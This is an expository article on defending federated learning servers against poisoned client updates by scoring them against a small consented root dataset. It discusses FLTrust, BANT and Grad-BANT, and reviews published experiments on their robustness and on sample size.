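# Small consented user samples as trusted data for federated learning servers

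## Why a federated server needs a few examples it can trust

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that never leaves the devices where people produced it. A central server sends a model to many clients, usually phones but sometimes companies or other organisations. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change, called an update. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), for data such as typed messages and photographs, which are often too private to collect in a data center. Google, Apple and Meta have since put it into production, and *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that reach millions of devices.

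A federated server receives updates from devices that the operator does not control, some of which may belong to an attacker, and it has no data that would show which updates improve the model. One remedy is to collect a few hundred labeled examples from a small number of consenting people and judge every update against those examples.

### One round of training

Our running example is a company with a fitness app on a million phones. The app uses the phone's motion sensors to guess whether the owner is walking, sitting, standing or climbing stairs. The company wants to make these guesses more accurate without collecting a million people's movement data.

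Training proceeds in rounds. The server first picks some of the clients, say 1,000 phones out of the million, and sends them the current model's parameters, a long list of numbers written $w$. Each phone trains the model on its own recordings, arrives at slightly different parameters $w_i$, and sends back the difference $g_i = w_i - w$. The server then combines the 1,000 updates into one, adds it to the model, and begins the next round.

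The rule for combining the updates is where security enters. McMahan's group proposed Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which takes a weighted mean:

$$g=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|D_i|}{N}\,g_i,\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha g$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients in the round, $|D_i|$ is the number of training examples on client $i$, $N$ is the total across those clients, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. A phone with 300 recordings gets three times the weight of a phone with 100.

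A phone records the habits of one owner, so its data is not a fair sample of everybody's. Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples come from the same distribution, and non-IID when they do not. In the fitness app, a postal worker's phone holds mostly walking and an office worker's mostly sitting, while a wheelchair user's phone holds patterns that hardly any other phone contains. Although McMahan and colleagues found that FedAvg tolerates such differences fairly well, many of the defenses against attackers do not.

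### What a malicious client can do

An attacker can register fake clients or take over real ones. Either way, the server receives a list of numbers of the right length and cannot see how the client produced it.

Plain averaging gives no protection against malicious clients. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single malicious client can make any weighted average equal any vector it chooses. If each of 1,000 clients has weight 1/1000 and the attacker wants the result $U$, the malicious client sends $1000\,U$ minus the sum of the other 999 updates. The honest contributions cancel and $U$ remains. This exact attack requires knowing every other client's update, but an attacker without that knowledge can still multiply a harmful update by a large factor so that it outweighs the rest.

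An attacker can corrupt either a client's training data or the update it sends to the server. Data poisoning changes the training data but not the training procedure. The simplest form is label flipping, in which a compromised phone keeps its sensor readings, relabels "climbing stairs" as "sitting", and then trains as normal. In update poisoning, usually called local model poisoning, the client can skip training and send whatever vector would do the most harm under the server's aggregation rule. Data poisoning is a special case of update poisoning, since an attacker can always train on false data and send the result. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) notes that earlier experiments also found update poisoning more effective than data poisoning against federated learning.

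The attacker may want to cause untargeted damage, which makes the model worse for everyone, or to plant a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only on inputs that contain a trigger the attacker chose. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), untargeted damage usually requires control of a large percentage of the clients and tends to be easy to notice because ordinary accuracy figures fall. With a backdoor, the fitness model might report "walking" whenever the sensor trace contains a certain short vibration and perform normally the rest of the time, so a routine accuracy check would miss the problem. Most backdoors fade if the compromised clients stop taking part regularly.

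NIST calls poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases it documents are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service, all of which kept learning from material that outsiders sent in. None was a federated phone model. The argument for defending such a model is based on simulated attacks and on the fact that anybody can install an app and become a client.

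### Rules that compare clients with one another

The older defenses replace the average with a rule that discards or outvotes outliers. Researchers call such rules Byzantine-robust, after "Byzantine failure", a failure in which a machine may send anything.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks the update with the closest neighbors. If at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, each client gets the score

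$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in\Gamma_i}\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert^2$$

where $\Gamma_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $g_i$. The server keeps the one update with the lowest score and throws the rest away. The restriction to near neighbors is there for a reason. If the score counted distances to all clients, two attackers could cooperate: one would send an absurdly remote vector that drags the center of the whole group away, and the other would propose that new center and win. Krum's guarantee holds when $2f+2<n$, so attackers must be a minority.

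Trimmed mean and median work on one parameter at a time. For the trimmed mean, the server sorts the values the clients propose, drops the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest, and averages the rest. For the median, it takes the middle value. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that, for a well-behaved class of problems, the error of both rules shrinks about as fast as any method could make it. Their proof, like the one for Krum, assumes that all honest machines draw their data from the same distribution.

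All three rules use only the clients' updates. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives a small example of why this is a problem. Three honest clients propose −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for one parameter; their mean is 0.1, so the parameter should rise. Two malicious clients propose −4 and −2. The median of the five numbers is −0.1, and a trimmed mean that drops two values from each end also gives −0.1. Both rules discard the extreme values but still move the parameter the wrong way. The server can't detect this mistake from the five numbers alone; it would have to know from another source that the parameter should rise.

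Cao and colleagues call this the lack of a "root of trust", and their experiments show how much harm it can do. An attack designed against Krum raised the error rate of a Krum-trained digit classifier from 10% to 90%. They gave the attacker full knowledge of every client's data and update, which is generous, but a defense is of little use if it works only against attackers who lack this knowledge.

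Non-IID data makes the server's problem worse even without an attacker. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) starts with a simple case in which half the clients hold the value +1 and half hold −1, with one client left over. The true mean is about zero, but Krum and the median both return +1 or −1 because no client holds a value near zero.

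They then trained digit classifiers in two settings. In the first, there was no attack, and 20 honest clients shared a dataset in which each digit was rarer than the one before. In the second, 5 of 25 clients were malicious and only copied one honest client's update, which gave that client's data too much influence. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Rule | No attack, IID | No attack, non-IID | Copying attack, IID | Copying attack, non-IID |
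|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

On non-IID data Krum and the median did worse than the undefended average in both settings. With no attacker present, the models they produced had in effect learned the two or three commonest digits and ignored the others. The copying attack is awkward for a different reason: a copied honest update is identical to the real thing, so no inspection of its contents can expose it. (Trusted data would not expose it either.)

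Such filtering harms people with unusual data. In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Krum never selected the honest clients that held unusual images, just as it never selected the attacker. In the fitness app, the same would happen to wheelchair users. Their updates lie far from most others, so a distance filter drops them round after round and the model never learns how they move. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) uses the term "robustness tax" for the loss of accuracy that honest clients bear whether or not anyone is attacking.

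The failure of Krum and the median does not prove that a server must have trusted examples, because some other rules do better without outside data. Centered clipping, the last row of the table, keeps every update but shortens those that lie beyond a set distance from a guess at the average. Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues propose, shuffles the updates into small groups, averages each group and passes the averages to a rule such as Krum. Groups of size $s$ reduce the variance between honest inputs by a factor of $s$. But one attacker contaminates a whole group's average, so the malicious share of the inputs can grow by the same factor.

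Neither repair is complete. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) reviews experiments with centered clipping and finds that the method's accuracy can still fall substantially when poisoning and non-IID data occur together. *ProDiGy* (2025) tested a range of robust rules on small photographs in ten classes, with strongly non-IID data and 3 malicious clients out of 10. Its own new rule held up better than the others, whose worst accuracies were often around 10%, the level of random guessing. Karimireddy's group also proved that when clients differ enough, convergence to the exact best model may be impossible while attackers are present.

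### The root dataset

Cao and colleagues get the missing reference from outside the client population. The server operator collects a small, clean, labeled dataset for the task, which they call the root dataset and other papers call a trust set or validation set. In their method, FLTrust, the server trains the current model on the root dataset to get a reference update, then weights each client's update by how closely its direction agrees with the reference. They suggest that about 100 examples can be enough. One of their six test datasets is for activity recognition on smartphones, the same task as in the fitness app.

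In the five-number example, a reference that pointed upward would exclude −4 and −2, and the parameter would rise as it should. It would also exclude the honest client that proposed −0.1. With a root dataset, the server compares each client with the sample instead of with the other clients, so the outcome for the wheelchair users depends heavily on whether the sample includes anybody like them.

Public data would be the easiest to obtain, but it may not resemble what the clients hold. McMahan and colleagues noted that people write differently in chat messages than in Wikipedia articles, and that the photos on a phone are probably unlike those on Flickr. That difference was one of their reasons for training on users' devices. The most useful reference data would therefore come from the users themselves, but collecting even some of it conflicts with the purpose of the system. In the original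 design, a client's training data is "never uploaded to the server", which its designers presented as an application of data minimization, the principle of collecting no more than a task requires. *Attack of the Tails* raised this objection to an earlier group of defenses, which use clean data to prune a network. It argued that access to representative clean data is itself a privacy problem in federated learning, which casts doubt on those defenses.

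A consented sample is meant as a compromise. It is a root dataset of examples that identifiable people, the contributors, agreed to hand over for this purpose. The fitness company plans on 200 contributors, who would each supply some labeled motion recordings. If all 200 come from the app's own users, they are 0.02% of the total, and the other 999,800 keep their recordings on their phones. Federated learning no longer protects the recordings that the 200 contributors supply, and the company takes on the ordinary legal duties of anyone who stores personal data.

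The company could recruit contributors from four groups. Volunteers answer a public call for examples and may not use the app. Opt-in users already have the app and agree, when it asks them, to share some of their recordings. Employees produce examples as part of their work. According to Cao, Google's employees did this by typing on the company's Gboard keyboard to create a root dataset for next-word prediction. Paid annotators produce or label examples for a fee. Here, an annotator could climb a flight of stairs with a phone in one pocket and label the recording "stairs".

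## How the server scores updates against the sample

FLTrust changes only the server's part of a training round. The phones train and send their updates exactly as they do under FedAvg.

### The FLTrust rule

The server copies the current model $w$ and trains the copy on the root dataset, with the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps as the clients. The resulting change is the reference update, $g_0$.

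It then compares the direction of each client's update with the direction of the reference, using cosine similarity:

$$c_i=\frac{\langle g_i,g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the inner product of the two vectors and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The trust score keeps the positive values and replaces the negative ones with zero:

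$$TS_i=\max(c_i,0)$$

A client that points away from the reference therefore has no influence in that round.

A malicious client could still point roughly the right way and send an enormous vector, so the server rescales every update to the length of the reference:

$$\bar g_i=\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i$$

Long updates shrink and short ones grow. Cao and colleagues lengthen the short ones on purpose, on the guess that small updates come mostly from honest clients. Last, the server averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score, and moves the model:

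$$g=\frac{\sum_i TS_i\,\bar g_i}{\sum_j TS_j},\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha g$$

Suppose the model has only two parameters, the reference update is (1, 0), and three clients respond.

| Client | Update | Length | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| B | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| C | (−10, 0) | 10 | 0 | (−1, 0) |

The scores add up to 1.4, so the aggregate is

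$$\frac{0.8\,(0.8,\,0.6)+0.6\,(0.6,\,0.8)}{1.4}\approx(0.71,\,0.69)$$

The plain mean of the three updates is about (−2.07, 1.53). Client C alone would have pushed the first parameter the wrong way.

The geometry limits what an attacker can do. Every accepted vector has the same length as the reference, so the average can't be longer than the reference. Every accepted vector also lies within 90 degrees of the reference, so the average keeps some component along it, however many clients the attacker controls. The attacker can still push the average sideways. A client at angle $\theta$ to the reference gets weight $\cos\theta$ and pushes sideways by $\sin\theta$, and the product is largest at 45 degrees. An attacker who knows the reference would therefore aim for a trust score of about 0.7 rather than oppose the reference outright.

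FLTrust also does not weight updates by how much data each client holds, so a malicious client gains nothing by claiming thousands of examples. The server leaves the reference update out of the average, so in the fitness app, the contributors' recordings would affect the model only through the scores and the common length.

### The 2021 experiments

Cao's group tested the rule on six datasets: handwritten digits in an IID and a non-IID split, pictures of clothing, small color photographs (CIFAR-10), tissue images from colorectal cancer patients, and motion-sensor data from the smartphones of 30 people. Most tests used 100 clients, but the tissue images used 40 and the motion data used 30, one per person. By default, 20% of the clients were malicious and the root dataset had 100 examples. Every client took part in every round, taking a single training step on one small batch.

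The researchers drew the root examples at random from the clients' clean data and then removed them from the clients. The motion data came from 30 people, so 100 random examples included about three from each person and covered nearly the whole population. A company with 200 contributors and a million users would have samples from only 0.02% of its users.

The attacks included label flipping and three update-poisoning attacks. One was optimized against Krum, and another, called the Trim attack, was optimized against the trimmed mean and the median. The third was adaptive and targeted FLTrust itself. The table gives the percentage of test examples that the final model got wrong. The "worst attack" columns show the highest percentage among these four attacks.

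| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FedAvg, worst attack | FLTrust, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, IID | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Digits, non-IID | 4 | 5 | 28 | 6 |
| Clothing | 10 | 11 | 90 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 18 | 90 | 20 |
| Phone activity | 3 | 4 | 32 | 5 |
| Tissue | 10 | 10 | 64 | 13 |

FLTrust under attack was at most four percentage points worse than FedAvg with no attack. On CIFAR-10, attacks raised the error of Krum, the trimmed mean and the median to between 72% and 90%.

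The adaptive attack matters most because a real attacker could read the FLTrust paper. The attacker is assumed to have full knowledge, including the reference update, and searches for the malicious updates that push the aggregate farthest opposite to its direction without an attack. FLTrust under this attack stayed close to the accuracy of FedAvg under no attack, even when up to 40% of clients were malicious on the phone data and up to 60% on CIFAR-10.

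Those figures warrant caution because the search may have been too limited to find a stronger attack. It starts from the Trim attack and tries to improve it by making random changes, ten per malicious client in each of ten passes, to vectors with one coordinate per model parameter. On all six datasets, the error under the adaptive attack equals the error under the Trim attack to two decimals. Either FLTrust left nothing to exploit or the search barely moved from its starting point. The search did work against a modified version of FLTrust, described next. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

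### What clipping and rescaling contribute

The same researchers tested the rule on the non-IID digits, removing its parts one at a time to see which ones matter. The table again gives test error in percent. The scaling attack plants a backdoor and multiplies the malicious update by the number of clients.

| Version | No attack | Label flipping | Trim attack | Scaling attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
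| Full FLTrust | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| No clipping at zero | 28 | 90 | 90 | 94 | 90 |
| No rescaling | 5 | 6 | 8 | 94 | 6 |
| Only long updates rescaled | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reference added to the average | 7 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 94 |
| Root dataset alone, no clients | 21 | – | – | – | – |

Clipping negative scores is necessary even when there is no attacker. In the three-client example, the scores without clipping are 0.8, 0.6 and −1. They add up to only 0.4, and dividing by that total gives an aggregate of (5, 2.4), which is more than five times as long as the reference. A second client like C would make the total negative and the aggregate (−5, −1.6), which points away from the reference. Honest clients with unusual data can also have slightly negative cosines, which may be how the error reached 28% without any attack.

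Leaving out the rescaling weakens the defense only against the scaling attack. The good result against the adaptive attack is weak evidence that rescaling is unnecessary, because that attack sends updates of exactly the reference's length, which rescaling would not change. Shortening long updates gives almost all of the protection, and lengthening short ones reduces the error by at most one percentage point.

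The sixth row shows why a company can't simply train on its sample, because 100 digits alone gave an error of 21%. The fifth row suggests that a small sample is more useful for scoring updates than for supplying one. Including the reference in the average with a trust score of 1 made the model slightly worse in ordinary conditions and let the adaptive attack destroy it, even though the reference is the only update the server can be sure is honest. According to the paper, a reference from so few examples is a poor update itself, and its high weight reduces the influence of the honest clients.

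### Scoring by loss

The server can also use a root dataset to test a client's update more directly, by applying it to the model and checking whether the model improves on the sample. Minghong Fang, Xiaoyu Cao and others tried a filter of this kind in 2020, a year before FLTrust appeared at a conference. It used a validation set to discard updates that looked harmful, but by Cao's account it failed in many cases.

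Zeno, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta proposed in 2019, also measures each update by its effect on held-out examples. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, describe its weakness: Zeno uses the scores mainly to drop the worst clients and then averages the rest more or less equally, so the server has to guess in advance how many clients are malicious. Their own method, BANT, turns the same measurement into a weight. If $\ell$ is the average loss on the sample and $\gamma$ the step size, a client's score is the fall in loss that its update would cause:

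$$\theta_i=\ell(w)-\ell(w+\gamma g_i)$$

The server sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total to get the weights. Because an honest update from a small batch can raise the loss by chance, BANT blends the new weights with those of earlier rounds. An update that doesn't lower the loss still has no influence in that round.

Scoring by loss and scoring by direction can rank the same clients differently. If the current model is at (0, 0) and the loss on the sample is half the squared distance from (1, 0), the best direction is (1, 0), the same reference as before. With a step size of 1, client A's update lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.2, so A scores 0.3. Client B's update, (3, 4), overshoots and raises the loss to 10, so B scores −9.5 and BANT ignores it. FLTrust accepts B's direction and discards its length, whereas the loss score is computed from the step exactly as the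 client sent it.

The two approaches also have different requirements for the sample. For direction scoring, training on the sample must produce an update that points in roughly the same direction as honest clients' updates and has a sensible length, since FLTrust gives every update the same length. Loss scoring requires no training on the sample, but the examples must show whether one client's small change helps or hurts the model, and the server must measure this separately for every client. With 1,000 phones in a round, the server must run 1,000 candidate models over the contributors' recordings, whereas FLTrust trains one model and computes 1,000 inner products. In Molodtsov and colleagues' test with only five clients, however, BANT's rounds were on average about a quarter shorter than FLTrust's, though FLTrust's times varied widely.

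Both methods need correct labels, and both can undervalue updates that help only users missing from the sample. An update that improves the model only for wheelchair users barely lowers the loss on a sample without wheelchair users, and it may be almost perpendicular to the reference, so either method would give it a score near zero.

Molodtsov and colleagues criticize Zeno and similar work because the guarantees on non-IID data assume that the server holds a representative sample of everyone's data. They call this assumption unrealistic and at odds with the privacy that federated learning promises. Their own analysis assumes that honest clients' data are reasonably similar to one another. In their experiment with heart recordings from five hospitals, BANT used a sample of 100 records from a public dataset that came from none of those hospitals.

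### Grad-BANT

A successor to BANT combines the two kinds of score. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, call it Grad-BANT. Leaving compression aside, its score is

$$\theta_i=\langle g_0,g_i\rangle-\frac{L\gamma}{2}\lVert g_i\rVert^2$$

The first term increases with the update's agreement with the reference. The second subtracts more for longer updates, and $L$ is a limit on how quickly the slope of the sample's loss can change. The formula comes from a standard bound in optimization. If $L$ is large enough, applying the update lowers the loss on the sample by at least $\gamma\theta_i$, so a positive score guarantees improvement on the sample. The server can compute the score without running the candidate model. In the example above, where $L$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, the bound is exact, and clients A, B and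 C get 0.3, −9.5 and −60, the same scores as under BANT.

The server then handles the scores much as BANT does. It drops the negative ones, normalizes the others and blends them with the weights from earlier rounds. If no client has a positive score, the server leaves the model unchanged.

Grad-BANT also saves bandwidth. Each client shortens its update by multiplying it by a random matrix, chosen to leave almost unchanged the inner products that the server uses for scoring. When 60% of the clients flipped their labels and each client sent a tenth of the usual amount of data, Grad-BANT reached 83.8% accuracy with such a matrix, compared with 54.6% when each client sent a random tenth of its update's entries.

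The convergence proof assumes a limit on how far the slope of the loss on the sample can differ from the honest clients' average slope. The squared error may have a constant part and a part that grows with the slope, but the growing part must stay smaller than the slope's squared length. Training can't remove the error that the constant part leaves behind.

### Later tests of FLTrust

Shestakov's group also compared Grad-BANT with older defenses, and FLTrust did badly. Ten clients trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 rounds, with the data split evenly. The group tested five attacks, of which only label flipping appeared in the 2021 FLTrust paper. In sign flipping, each malicious client reverses the sign of its honest update, and in the random vector attack it sends noise. In ALIE ("A Little Is Enough"), malicious clients send the honest average with every coordinate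 shifted slightly, so that they stay within the normal spread. In IPM (inner product manipulation), they send the honest average with its sign reversed and its length changed. The table gives the best test accuracy in percent, with the malicious share of clients in the header.

| Method | No attack | Label flipping, 60% | Sign flipping, 60% | Random vectors, 40% | ALIE, 60% | IPM, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
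| FedAvg | 91.7 | 27.6 | 33.1 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| Centered clipping with bucketing | 84.0 | 89.7 | 89.1 | 13.4 | 14.3 | 10.0 |
| Zeno | 91.9 | 36.1 | 85.9 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 12.4 |
| FLTrust | 76.7 | 70.4 | 59.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Grad-BANT, half the data sent | 91.0 | 86.2 | 87.8 | 62.0 | 53.9 | 82.7 |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy. In this table, only Grad-BANT learned anything useful under the last three attacks. However, three other entries in the full comparison, all with the prefix TS, beat it against random vectors and ALIE, with accuracy above 85%.

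One reason the method did worse here than in 2021, when it lost at most four points, is that the attacks were stronger. Between 40% and 70% of the clients were malicious, compared with a default of 20% in 2021. This may explain most of the difference for ALIE. More than half of the clients sent ALIE vectors, which stay close to the honest average and so can agree with the reference well enough to earn positive scores.

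In the first column, where there was no attacker, FLTrust needed 84 rounds to reach 60% accuracy and FedAvg needed 16, so attack strength can't explain the gap. A plausible cause is that FLTrust rescales every client update to the length of the server's reference update. In the 2021 setup, the server and the clients each took one step per round, so their updates had similar lengths. In the newer setup, each client did about 62 steps' worth of training per round. If the server takes fewer steps on its small sample, or already fits the sample well, its reference update is short, and FLTrust shortens every honest update to match. A different learning rate could offset this. Shestakov and colleagues tuned every method by grid search, so a simple failure to tune FLTrust is unlikely, but the result depends on which settings the search covered.

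FLTrust's failures under random vectors and IPM are harder to explain with the published rule. The network has about 11 million parameters, so a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.0003 with any fixed direction. FLTrust should give that vector almost no weight unless the honest updates agree with the reference hardly better than chance. Such weak agreement seems doubtful, because FLTrust still reached 59.4% when 60% of the clients sent their honest updates with the sign reversed. IPM also reverses an honest direction, so a reference good enough for FLTrust to reject the first attack should also let it reject the second. The table reports the best accuracy at any point in training, so a figure of 10% means that the model never learned.

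*Trial and Trust* reports a similar pattern on the heart recordings. Its main measure there is the square root of sensitivity times specificity, which is 1 for a perfect detector. For atrial fibrillation, FLTrust scored 0.95 both with no attack and when 60% of the clients flipped labels. It fell to 0.62 under random vectors, 0.06 under IPM and 0.02 under ALIE, while BANT stayed near 0.95 throughout. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute these drops to FLTrust's dependence on an honest majority, but the FLTrust formula contains no majority condition, and only 40% of the clients were malicious in the ALIE test.

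The two comparisons share two authors, so the second does not independently confirm the first, and a fault in a shared implementation could affect both. Some of the newer figures are also odd. Centered clipping with bucketing did better with 60% of the clients flipping labels than with none, and Shestakov and colleagues report 91.3% accuracy for Grad-BANT in their text but 84.0% for the same run in their table. FLTrust seems sensitive to its setup, and its vulnerability to ALIE may well be a real weakness. The failures under random vectors and IPM look more like a problem of implementation or tuning. Settling the matter would require someone to publish FLTrust's trust scores for each round under these attacks.

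### A test with 1,000 retained images

A third group, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), published such scores for milder attacks in *Federated Art Chase*. In their teaching exercise, ten clients with non-IID data improve a model that recognizes simple sketches of ten things, such as a circle, a star or a donut. The provider had already trained the model centrally, and the clients adjusted only its last layer, which has 12,810 parameters. As its root dataset, the server kept 1,000 images from the central training, 100 per class.

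One attack relabeled circles as donuts. In the other, malicious clients planted a backdoor by drawing a fixed pattern of 32 white pixels in the corner of 20% of their images and labeling those images "donut". The table shows how often, in percent, the final model made the attacker's chosen mistake after 50 rounds.

| Malicious clients | Relabeled circles, FedAvg | Relabeled circles, FLTrust | Backdoor, FedAvg | Backdoor, FLTrust |
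|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 12.6 | 0.8 | 21.9 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 31.3 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 97.8 | 97.8 | 54.7 | 50.2 |

The relabeling attack had no effect when 50% of the clients were malicious because those five clients held only a fifth of the circles, while the three malicious clients in the 30% run held almost two thirds. With no attacker, FLTrust did not measurably reduce accuracy, but it lengthened the runs by about 6%. It hardly helped when every client was malicious.

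These conditions favor the defense. The root images came from the same source as the test images, and the attackers did not try to evade FLTrust. The sample was also ten times as large as in the 2021 experiments, with far fewer trainable parameters. Each setting ran only once. Still, the result shows that an independent implementation can behave as Cao's group described.

Scoring weakens clients' privacy because the server must see each client's update separately. Perifanis and Pavlidis recovered all the labels from a single update computed on five sketches, though not recognizable copies of the drawings. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that shows the server only the combined update, would hide the individual updates, but in its ordinary form it would also prevent the server from scoring them.

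### Why a clean sample can miss a backdoor

FLTrust never fully excluded a malicious client in the sketch experiment, because all ten clients had positive trust scores in every round of every run. Averaged over the rounds, honest clients scored 0.38 to 0.43 and malicious clients scored 0.16 to 0.29.

Most of a backdoored update comes from ordinary, useful training. In the sketch experiment, 80% of each attacker's images were clean, and learning from them moves the model in much the same direction as learning from the root dataset. The trigger adds another change to the update, but no image in the root dataset has the trigger, so nothing in the reference opposes that change.

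In the two-parameter example, suppose the first parameter governs ordinary recognition and the second governs only the response to the trigger. The reference is (1, 0) because no example in the sample affects the second parameter. A malicious client sends (0.6, 0.8) and gets a trust score of 0.6. The backdoor lowers the score by turning the update away from the reference, but the score stays positive. An honest client whose second parameter changed because of a rare but real kind of movement would send the same vector and get the same score.

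Scoring by loss doesn't solve the problem because, as in a routine accuracy check, the test data doesn't contain the backdoor's trigger. In the fitness app, none of the 200 contributors has recorded the vibration that serves as the trigger, and the company can't ask them to because it doesn't know what the trigger is. More clean recordings of the same sort would make the reference more accurate but still wouldn't include the trigger.

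FLTrust counters backdoors mostly by diluting them. In the sketch experiment, where half of the clients were malicious, their combined weight fell from 50.1% under FedAvg to 26.6% under FLTrust. The backdoor's success rate fell much further, which Perifanis and Pavlidis take as a sign that equalizing the lengths of the updates also matters. The 2021 results fit this explanation. The backdoor succeeded at most 3% of the time against FLTrust, but that attack relied on multiplying the malicious update by the number of clients, which rescaling cancels.

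Dilution may only delay the backdoor. With half of the clients malicious, the backdoor's success rate under FLTrust rose from 3.0% to 4.0% over the last ten of the 50 rounds and was still climbing when training stopped.

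## How many examples are enough

In published tests, about 100 random examples were usually enough for a server to score updates, although a model trained on those examples alone performed badly. Most tests used small images in ten classes. A company collecting examples from real people may well need more, because 100 examples cannot cover a task with many classes and examples from the same person resemble one another.

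### Tests of sample size

Cao and colleagues varied the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples on the non-IID digits. The default of 100 was enough to withstand the attacks, and larger root datasets lowered the errors only slightly. Training on 100 digits alone gave an error of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

Extra examples may have helped so little in these experiments because FLTrust's server trained on a random batch of only 32 root examples in each round, whether the root dataset held 100 or 500. A larger dataset only gave the server more examples to draw from, so errors in the reference repeated less from round to round. A server that used its whole sample in every round might benefit more from a larger sample.

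Shestakov and colleagues tested Grad-BANT with samples of 100 to 2,000 examples in their usual CIFAR-10 setup. Six of the ten clients flipped labels, and training lasted only 100 rounds. They also trained the same network on the sample alone, with as many training steps as one client would take in 200 rounds. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Images in the sample | Rounds to reach 80% | Best accuracy, with clients | Accuracy after round 100, with clients | Best accuracy, sample alone |
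|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 | 84.4 | 68.3 | 28.7 |
| 500 | 65 | 84.1 | 67.4 | 43.9 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 83.9 | 62.2 | 54.2 |
| 1,500 | 65 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 60.9 |
| 2,000 | 66 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 65.3 |

Sample size had almost no effect on the best accuracy or the speed of training, but it greatly affected a model trained on the sample alone, which still lagged by more than 18 points at 2,000 images. A sample of 100 trusted images was enough for the server to make use of the roughly 20,000 correctly labeled images that the four honest clients held between them.

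By the last round (fourth column), accuracy had dropped to between 62% and 68% with samples of 1,000 images or fewer, while the two largest samples stayed near their best. Shestakov and colleagues conclude that size mainly affects stability late in training. The evidence is thin, since each figure describes a single round, they report no repeated runs for these sizes, and the sample of 1,000 ended lower than the sample of 100. If the effect is real, a company with a small sample would have to stop training at the right moment, and it would need held-out examples to recognize when. A hundred would probably be enough, because the standard error on an accuracy of 84% would be about 4 points.

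The paper's text gives higher figures for the runs with clients, 89.4% with 100 images and 91.3% with 1,500. The table is more believable, because Grad-BANT reached only 86.2% under this attack even after twice as many rounds. A larger sample helps slightly according to the text and not at all according to the table, but in both, scoring clients is far better than training on the sample alone.

Two other defenses need different numbers of examples because they use the root dataset differently. *Defending the Edge* (2025) compares the internal representations of the clients' models instead of the directions of their updates. It tested root datasets of 32 to 512 images on CIFAR-10 against Neurotoxin, a backdoor attack. Even 32 images reduced the attack's success rate to 3.63%, from about 95% without the defense. Sixty-four images were sufficient, and larger sets did about as well.

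*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) tested much larger sets, from 2,000 to 6,000 images, and found that accuracy fell as the set shrank. Its method, BR-DRAG, mixes some of the reference into every client's update. With the paper's settings, an update whose cosine similarity to the reference is 0.35 becomes about one third reference and two thirds client update. Errors in the reference therefore enter the model directly, as they did in the FLTrust variant that added the reference to the average. This probably makes BR-DRAG more sensitive to sample size than a method that uses the reference only for scoring. The paper is inconsistent about whether the set-size test used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, so 2,000 images could mean 200 per class or 20.

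### Why judging takes less data than learning

A simple model of noise shows how 100 examples can be too few to learn from but enough to judge with. The gradient is the vector of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and a training step moves the model against it. Let $G$ be the true gradient, averaged over all the clients' data. A single example gives $G$ plus noise, because one photograph or recording doesn't represent the whole task well. Let $r$ be the noise-to-signal ratio of one example, the average squared length of its noise divided by the squared length of $G$.

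If the noise is independent from one example to the next, averaging $n$ examples divides its squared length by $n$. In a model with many parameters, the remaining noise is almost perpendicular to $G$. The signal and the noise are then the two short sides of a right triangle, and the reference gradient is the long side. Its cosine with the true gradient is

$$\cos\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r/n}}$$

Suppose $r$ is 100, so the noise in one example is ten times as long as the signal. This value is only illustrative, since $r$ depends on the task, the model and the stage of training. The second column of the table below shows how fast the reference improves.

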